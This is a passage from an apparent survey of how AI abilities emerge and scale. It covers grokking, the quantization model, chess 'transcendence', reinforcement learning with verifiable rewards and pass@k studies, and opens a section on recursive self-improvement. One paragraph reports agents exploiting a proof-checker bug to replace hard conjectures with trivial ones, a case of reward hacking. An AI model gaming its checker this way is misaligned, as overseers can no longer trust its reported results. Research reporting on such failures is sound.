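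In one run, a network was trained on half of the division table. It answered those equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to master it. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For another operation, networks trained on about a quarter of the table took 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise for each further percentage point removed. For some operations, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

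Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 30 gives 17, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The trained network adds by treating numbers as positions on a circle:

1. It converts the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same with b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the wave repeats as a runs from 0 to 113.
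2. It combines these values to get the position of the sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single wave gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five values of k. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

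Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves made the network perform clearly worse, while removing everything except the five waves made it perform slightly better.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. One measure was the loss that the network would have with only the five waves in its output. The other was its loss on the training sums without those waves, which shows how far it still relies on memorised answers. The measures revealed three phases:

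| Passes through the training data | What happens inside the network | Results on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums and makes no use of the waves | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The wave algorithm gradually takes over | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | A jump to nearly 100 per cent |

The jump therefore came after a long, steady build-up that the test scores did not show. Presumably the memorised answers interfered with the new algorithm until training removed them.

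Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the wave algorithm, so weight decay favours the algorithm once the network has both. Their networks did not grok this task without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simpler solutions. But weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues' network grokked the division table without it.

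*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a harder test of the idea that two solutions compete. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used the idea to predict two further effects, then observed both. A network that has learned the general solution can lose it if it continues training on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may grok only partly.

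The delay can also be created or removed without changing the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that learn from images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learn arithmetic. The survey attributes the difference to the size of the initial weights.

This method is less useful for forecasting because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm before they could measure progress towards it, which the survey describes as the usual procedure. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Someone who watched the first 5,000 passes without knowing about the five waves would have seen a network that had memorised its sums and stopped improving.

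### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain how sudden gains in individual abilities can add up to a loss that falls smoothly as networks grow. It assumes that knowledge and skill come in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks.

Some units help with prediction more often than others. Rank them by how often they help, and suppose that the network needs unit k for a fraction p(k) of all tokens, where

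p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

Here a is a positive number, and Z is a constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. Learning a common unit lowers the loss more than learning a rare one, so the model assumes that networks learn the units in order of frequency. Whenever a network needs a unit that it lacks, it incurs an extra loss d. After it has learned n units, the average extra loss is

d × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ (d / (aZ)) × n^(−a)

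The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve x^(−(a+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−a)/a. This is a smooth power law, like the scaling laws developers observe. If every unit takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the network's size, so the loss falls with size by the same power law.

For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues estimated a at about 0.083. At that value, having ten times as many units lowers the extra loss by 17 per cent, and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many. The 1,000th unit would be needed for only about one token in 22,000, so the average loss would barely change even if the network acquired that unit in a single jump.

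Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 puzzles, controlling how often each one appeared. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to answer whether three places in it contained an odd or even number of ones. The three places were fixed for each puzzle, but the network wasn't told which they were. The most common puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. On each puzzle, the network's loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common puzzles, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, as the formula predicts.

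Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For a few tokens, the loss dropped sharply at a single size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a token in this larger group involves many units. But they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, and they acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation.

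They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how small changes to each weight would affect the model's prediction. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

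*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with further training. The paper's "Domino" model, in which each new skill takes about as long to learn as the previous one, seems to match published results better on this point, though neither model fully describes scaling.

The quantization model suggests a way to forecast how much training text a network needs to learn a skill. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, a skill that is half as common requires twice as much text. Researchers can count the examples when they have put them into the data themselves. Counting is much harder for a skill like finding the flaw in a proof, because they would have to identify the passages in a huge collection of text that this skill makes easier to predict.

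### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues treat the units as independent, although they suggest a hierarchy might be more realistic. If a task requires several skills at once, the chances of success at each one multiply, as they do for each token in a longer answer, so the combined ability appears later than the individual skills and then improves faster. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) explores this idea with diffusion models, a type of image generator, on an artificial task.

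*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, explains that such abilities are still not easy to forecast because often nobody knows how to break a difficult task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) seems to conflict with the idea of late, fast improvement. In its theory, a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills.

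Arora and Goyal imagine that every piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that simple questions can test whether a model understands it. One of their examples is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on that question. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes like this account for the part of the loss above its minimum possible value. Under a standard scaling law, that part roughly halves when the model and its data both become ten times larger, so the mistakes should become about half as common too. Because texts draw their skills at random, the remaining mistakes cannot all be concentrated in texts that need particular combinations, so the model gets better at most combinations as it gets better at the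 single skills.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Multiplying probabilities suits a task that fails if any one of several separate steps fails. Arora and Goyal count mistakes on ordinary pieces of text, each of which already involves several skills.

The theory also gives a reason to expect that a model can do more than repeat what it has read. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model competent at even a tenth of these sets must therefore combine skills in ways it never encountered in training. However, the theory assumes the scaling law and does not identify the skills, so it cannot predict which combinations will be useful or what anyone could do with them.

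Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the order in which actual language models learn tasks. They examined four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using copies saved during up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested these copies on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", and a combination also puts the result in capitals.

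The models learned these tasks in much the same order, even when they came from different developers and had different training data. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between two models was 0.81. Liu and colleagues got this figure by counting a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy. When they instead measured each model against its own best performance, the agreement was much weaker.

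In 54 of the 76 cases examined, the ability to do a combined task appeared no earlier than the ability to do its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of the parts, and in three before both. In those 22 cases, the model may have a way of doing the combined task that doesn't use the parts as people describe them, or the tests of the parts may be harder than they look.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combination would change during training, without using test scores from that combination. They compared the model's internal activity on the combination with its activity on other tasks, then based their prediction on the learning curves of the most similar tasks. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The prediction errors were larger in every model when the researchers used only simple tasks for comparison, so the learning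 curves of the parts do not fully determine that of the combination.

This is the best evidence here that learning in larger networks follows a regular order. The method can't forecast a new ability, though, because it records internal activity only from examples that the model answers correctly. It can reconstruct how a model learned a task only after some version of the model can do it.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that models learn facts related to what they already know more efficiently than wholly unfamiliar ones, which also suggests that new learning depends on old. According to the review, when a model continues training on new facts, it quickly forms a rough, inefficient set of connections for recalling them. Further training refines these connections, but their layout stays largely stable.

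### A threshold in the connections

Percolation theory, which physicists first used to study how liquid passes through porous material, offers another explanation of sudden gains. If someone adds links at random among a very large number of points, the points form only small clusters while they average fewer than one link each. Above that average, a single giant cluster appears, containing about 18 per cent of the points at an average of 1.1 links and about 58 per cent at 1.5.

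*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies percolation to transformers that learn a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. Zhao's book on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains the general idea. The points are regularities the network has learned, such as a rule of grammar or a concept, and a link joins two that can work together. A network may learn regularities at a steady rate but gain little from them while they remain in small clusters. Once a large cluster forms, the network can suddenly combine many of them.

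The average number of links has a critical value of 1, like the reproduction factor k in a nuclear reactor, but is much harder to measure. To apply percolation theory to a frontier model, researchers would need to know which regularities it has learned and which of them can work together. They can specify these for an artificial language, but nobody has mapped them for ordinary text.

### Separating the causes of a jump

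Zhao distinguishes three possible causes of a jump on a chart:

- Measurement effects: these include the strict scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues described, and also the mixing of easy and hard questions in one score.
- Finite-size transitions: the change is gradual in any real network, but it becomes steeper in larger ones and would be a perfect step in an infinitely large one.
- Formation of a mechanism: the network develops an internal procedure that it did not have before, such as an induction head.

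In Zhao's formula for finite-size transitions, the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν), where s is the scale of the network and ν is a constant that researchers have to measure. If ν were 2, a network with 100 times the scale would have a transition one tenth as wide. Theorists can derive sharp boundaries of this kind for simplified attention. Such a model memorises its training tasks when there are too few different ones, but with enough variety it learns to work out new tasks from examples in the input.

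Zhao asks for four kinds of evidence that a mechanism has formed: an internal feature that predicts the ability, an experiment showing that removing the feature removes the ability, another showing that restoring the feature restores the ability, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Research on induction heads nearly meets this standard in small models. The mechanism behind grokking on modular addition is well understood, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the ability would suddenly appear.

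In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a sudden change in a much less artificial setting. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from random fragments to coherent words. Word lengths, vocabulary and related statistics shifted together, while the ordinary loss curve showed no obvious transition.

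This finding shows that a small model's output can reorganise in a way that isn't visible in the loss. But these statistics describe the model's output text, so they cannot identify a mechanism inside the model. They also don't entirely rule out a measurement effect, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are correct.

### From small models to frontier models

These studies show that in small networks, a useful internal procedure can grow for a long time before test scores improve, and that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. They also partly explain why one ability comes before another.

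To apply any of these theories to a frontier model, researchers would need information that nobody has in advance. The quantization model requires the frequency of every relevant skill in the training data. Composition requires a list of the parts of the task and how reliable each one is, and percolation requires a map of how the parts connect. For an ability such as proving a famous conjecture, researchers can at best guess at these things. They could look for the mechanism after a model has succeeded, as Nanda and colleagues did with addition, but even that tiny network took a great deal of manual work to analyze, and the resulting measures apply only to one task.

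When an ability appears also depends on choices that developers often change. In the small networks, these included the share of the data used for training, the initial weights, weight decay and the length of the input. A simpler solution can also delay a better one. Zhao describes transformers that learn to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They may first give every symbol equal probability, then rely on how common each symbol is, and only later use the preceding symbol. A larger model with different data could pass through these stages at different times or settle on a different solution.

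Most of this research concerns networks that learn to predict text or fill in tables, whereas recent frontier models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Zhao describes a possible sequence there too, in which models first become reliable at individual steps and then start to explore different strategies, which improves their reasoning. A forecast based only on the training text would miss these gains.

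The theories also differ on which abilities a network can gain from prediction alone. In the quantization model, a network acquires a skill only if the skill helps to predict its training data, so a skill that would not help to predict any human text would never appear. Arora and Goyal's theory allows for more abilities, because a model can combine familiar skills in ways that no text contains. Neither theory establishes how much of what a superintelligence would need to do could be done with such combinations.

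## Whether training can take a model beyond human level

It is doubtful that pretraining limits a language model to human level, and developers no longer rely on pretraining alone. The argument for a limit is that pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people wrote. A network that did this perfectly would give each continuation the probability it has among human writers, so its text would be about as good as theirs, mistakes included. The model might therefore approach human level and then stop improving, because it has nobody better to learn from.

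### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives examples of text that is easy to produce but hard to predict. One is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply 89 by 97 and write the result first. To predict "89" after "8,633", a network has to factor the number. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product.

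Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that the scientists themselves may have been unable to predict. A writer may have spent days on an essay, but the network must predict each token with a fixed number of layers. Predicting a person's mistakes can also take more understanding than making them.

The loss therefore keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human level. Several commenters accepted this but objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the network's task is harder than being a human. They thought the claim compared a task with a level of performance. People also have tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as chess.

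A bigger problem is that training may not produce a skill even when that skill is rewarded. The ability to factor large numbers, for example, would lower the loss on very few tokens. If networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, as Michaud and colleagues propose, they would learn almost everything else before factoring. Even a network with superhuman skill at prediction would use it to predict what people write. Given the first half of a bad proof, it should continue with the kind of mistakes its writer would make, so something besides training on prediction has to direct its skill towards correct answers.

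### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler way for a predictor to outperform the sources of its training data. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict moves in human chess games, drawn from a public collection of about a billion. Each model was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. It received the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or a picture of the board.

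How such a model picks its move depends on a setting called temperature, τ. If the network gives a move the probability p, the usual procedure plays that move with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the good move in some position, while the others scatter evenly over six bad ones:

| Temperature | Chance that the model plays the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
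| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

When the sampling temperature is close to zero, the model always plays the most popular move. This amounts to a majority vote among the players in its training data, and the vote can be right even if no single player finds the good move more than 40 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a perfect predictor cannot outperform the best of its sources if it reproduces their probabilities. But at a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably ones where weak players tend to blunder.

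The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its training games were less varied, and the researchers suggest that 1000-rated players play like 1500-rated players who make random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones. A vote removes the mistakes that people make independently but keeps the ones they share. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

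Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who held many false beliefs. With 100 experts, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts and wrong in different ways, the model got more than 80 per cent right through the voting effect. The paper describes two further ways a model can surpass its sources. It can do well when experts write mainly about what they know, because the best-informed sources then dominate each topic. It may also combine facts known to different experts. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model may be able to work out the founder's birthplace.

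This helps explain how one chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence. No person has such breadth, which every definition of superintelligence requires. But to go far beyond the best people in a field, a model needs evidence other than how many people gave an answer to tell whether it is right.

### Learning from checked answers

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, got this evidence from the rules of a game. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games, by repeating a loop:

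1. A network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead through possible continuations. Its choice is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
3. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search chose, and to predict who actually won.

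The next search starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. Nothing in the loop depends on how well people play, and AlphaZero beat the strongest existing chess programs, which were already far better than any person. But the loop needs an exact simulation of the world and an unambiguous way to tell who won, and most intellectual work has neither.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's work by comparing a final answer with the known one, running a program's tests or checking a formal proof. Developers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, each solution scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each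 score with the group's average. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25. The right solutions score 0.75 above the average, so training makes them more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek applied this in 2025 to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce R1-Zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that R1-Zero got no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward it for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. Nature Asia reports that it scored 77.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek says the model learned on its own to check its working, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in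 Landmark Paper*.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second model, R1, which DeepSeek trained in four stages to address these problems. The company first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Third, it had the model produce many answers, kept the best, and trained on those along with other material, about 800,000 examples in all. The fourth stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. The third stage resembles AlphaZero's loop, since the model trains on a selection of its own attempts.

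R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same benchmark, less than two points above R1-Zero, so human examples of reasoning added very little to the score. Nature Asia reports that R1 had not yet improved much at software engineering.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

R1-Zero's score doesn't show where the ability came from. The pretrained model might already have been able to solve the problems on rare attempts, in which case reinforcement learning made it reliable without giving it new abilities.

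Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and before reinforcement learning a model solves one of them 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. Afterwards it solves the first 95 per cent of the time and the second never. Its average score on a single try has risen from 7.5 to 47.5 per cent. But if it gets 128 tries at each problem and needs to succeed only once, its average score has fallen from about 99.9 to 50 per cent.

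That was roughly the pattern Yue and colleagues found in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Reinforcement learning improved the score on one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the original models caught up with the trained ones and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 tries before reinforcement learning than after it. On a hard competition test, the original model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

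Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Programs that pass a full set of tests are even harder to produce by luck. Training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one did widen the range of problems it could solve, so the evaluation can detect new ability.

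Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Only about ten features changed much, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Strengthening such features in the original model recovered about 80 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the early improvement therefore came from laying out answers the way the grading program expected.

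After a further 2,000 training steps, the share of answers that were correct regardless of format rose from 30 to about 41 per cent. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others, known as ProRL, which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But Du and colleagues also examined 29 problems that a related model got right only after training, and the original model solved all of them when allowed up to 64 tries, which suggests that training had not expanded its range.

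*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the many-tries test can hide new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts during training. If that is its true success rate, it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 tries, since the chance of failing every time is (7/8)^256, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it can make the model repeat the solutions it already uses most and abandon others, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the single-try score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

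When they followed individual problems, they found that a fair number the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but that more went from solvable to unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Their method penalises wrong answers directly, so a model can learn from a problem even if every attempt fails. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. Chance wouldn't explain the overall rise after training on the hard problems.

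The cleanest experiment controls what the model saw in pretraining, which nobody can do with a commercial model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small transformers on artificial word problems that took between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as right only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length improved the score when the model had one try, but not when it had 128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, the score with 128 tries rose too, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations that the model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were far too hard brought little benefit.

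Reinforcement learning still depended on pretraining. The researchers also tested whether the model could transfer its skill to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded when very simple examples of the setting made up 1 per cent.

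This largely reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested kinds of problems that pretraining covers heavily, where reinforcement learning had little left to add. Gains appear at the edge of what a model can do, and as the model improves, harder problems come within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds a training method on this idea. The method finds problems near the edge, offers guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the result. It raised scores with both 1 and 256 tries per problem. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the teacher's guidance can bring in new ability, just as a stronger model's written reasoning can.

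For long tasks, the distinction between drawing out an ability a model already has and adding a new one becomes less clear. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and a model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete the solution once in ten billion tries, so in practice nobody could get the solution out of it, even though it can sometimes do each step. If training on the separate steps raises each to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities in this way, from simpler ones that the model already had.

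Most of these experiments used models with between 100 million and 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, so they provide little evidence of how far the process can go in frontier models. They do suggest a plausible mechanism for exceeding human level. A model practises on problems it can barely solve, a checker picks out the successes, training on them makes such problems routine, and the next set of problems is harder. This process has no built-in limit at human ability, but it requires a supply of problems at each level of difficulty and a checker that remains reliable when the answers are beyond any person.

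### Results beyond earlier human work

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers and a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which a fluid under an outside force develops an infinite value in finite time. OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each produced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

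Two earlier systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also made discoveries, using a language model to guide a search through possible programs. Genewein and colleagues credit them with new mathematical constructions and algorithms that go beyond their training data, including faster ways to multiply matrices. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many with proofs written for Lean. These examples show what the systems can do, but they don't show how reliable the systems are because the list leaves out failures.

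A majority vote among the people who wrote the training data cannot explain these results, because none of them had a proof. The many-tries argument is also much weaker here, because even if a pretrained model gives some tiny probability to every correct proof, so does a program that types at random. In mathematics, training on human writing does not necessarily limit a model to the writers' level.

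There is good evidence that present methods can exceed human work in mathematics, but how they do so is only partly understood. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long searches at the time of use all contribute to a system's abilities, but they improved together, so the results don't show which of them was responsible. OpenAI's loss record suggests that better pretraining mattered, but no published experiment has removed one component at a time from a system of this strength.

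### Work without an answer key

Superintelligence would have to exceed people at nearly everything, including work that nobody has a way to check. The evidence that training can take models beyond human level is weaker for that kind of work. Genewein and colleagues report that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. They also say the models' rapid progress on standard tests may reflect mastery of what people have already defined and can verify.

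The training methods are a likely explanation. A proof is either valid or not, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from the results, but nobody can write a program that reliably recognises an important finding. Developers can train another model to judge findings, but the model that learns from those judgements can also learn the judge's errors.

DeepSeek's training of R1 reflected this difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that DeepSeek used only fixed rules to score answers on the reasoning tasks. It added a neural network that scores answers by people's preferences only in the last stage, once the model reasoned well. Science News notes that such preferences are subjective, which makes them less suitable as a reward than answers a computer can verify.

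AI systems can exploit even a checker for mathematical proofs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. The stronger a system is, the more ways it can find to score well without doing the task. Rewarding each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer helped in experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, but they had a complete record of the correct steps, which nobody has for a new problem.

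Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as unsolved for general ability above the human level. AI could help create harder tests, for example by writing problems for other systems to solve. Another option is to judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but feedback on those is rare and slow. A system might also apply what it learned in mathematics to other work, though success at proofs doesn't show how much would carry over.

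### Data, cost and concepts

The supply of human text may also limit training, because models are growing faster than people write. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable text within this decade. Repeated training on unfiltered model output stops helping and can make models worse. Filtered output can still help, because a model that uses extra computation to search, check and revise can produce text better than its usual answers, and developers can train the next model on that text. Simulations and practice tasks provide more data, and developers can expand both by adding computing power.

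How well this works again depends on the checker. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that AI developers have always had enough text but lack independent evidence of whether it is true. They propose getting that evidence from commerce, for example from whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives. Both work for Alibaba, which runs trading platforms of the kind they recommend, and they have not run the experiments they propose to test their claim. But unlike a shortage of text, the lack of evidence they describe would explain why models have advanced so far in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

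Cost is a more ordinary constraint. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three trends from the past decade to get this figure. Each year, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, which gives 11.25. If all three trends lasted another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about ten billion.

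The spending trend cannot last that long. Growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by about 9,500 in a decade, taking it from $100 billion a year to several times the output of the world economy. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still cut the cost of a given task by a factor of about four each year, by the cautious estimate of Genewein and colleagues, or about a million in ten years. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years. But better algorithms come partly from larger experiments, so algorithmic progress might also slow if spending stopped growing.

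Cheaper computation helps less than these figures suggest if each gain in ability requires multiplying computation by a larger factor than the last. Enough revenue from AI could fund its expansion, but nobody can yet predict how ability, revenue and investment will affect one another. Cost seems more likely to determine when progress slows than to stop it specifically at human level.

The last proposed limit does concern the human level directly. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, suggests that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, since it would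 lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

That is probably true, but no person of that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, telescopes, and many intermediate theories that they tested and corrected. A fair comparison would give the model instruments and the chance to learn from its own discoveries. Lerchner argues more fundamentally that computation cannot find new basic concepts without a being that has experiences and can connect symbols to the physical world. This argument depends on a disputed view of the mind, and a superintelligence would need useful concepts whether or not it experienced anything.

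Small networks do form internal concepts that nobody gave them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied received arbitrary symbols and came to represent them as positions on a circle. AlphaZero developed its own judgement of board positions without seeing a human game. In both cases, people had already chosen a closed world with fixed rules. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to classify. The questions came from people. A proof may recombine known ideas in a way that nobody had tried, or contain a new idea that mathematicians will use for decades. Mathematicians will need time to tell which of the AI proofs contain such new ideas.

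If models trained on text turn out to be limited to human concepts, Genewein and colleagues see two ways forward. Many human-level systems might together achieve what no single one could, or developers might train models to form concepts from raw observations and by acting in the world. The second would be slower than training on text, because new concepts in physics or biology have to be tested in experiments. A model could propose many theories of ageing quickly, for example, but testing them in mice would still require waiting for the mice to age.

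## AI systems that improve AI systems

Developing AI is intellectual work, so an AI system good enough at it could help develop its successor, which could then help even more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It differs from the loop that improved AlphaZero, whose training method people had fixed in advance, because AI systems also change the training method. If this made AI ability grow very fast, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

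### The argument from Good to Yudkowsky

Good made the argument in 1965, directly after defining an ultraintelligent machine. It has four steps:

- The machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
- Its successors do the same, and human intelligence is "left far behind".

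Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that it only implies the repetition in the last step. The third step is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the idea that because people built the first machine, a better designer than any person should be able to build a better one. Thousands of people build a modern AI system together, however, so a machine that is better than each of them individually may not be better than all of them together. A better designer could also fail if the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

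Chalmers spelled out the repetition in his 2010 article. He calls the first machine more intelligent than people AI₁ and its creator AI₀, which may be a whole community. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. His argument then runs:

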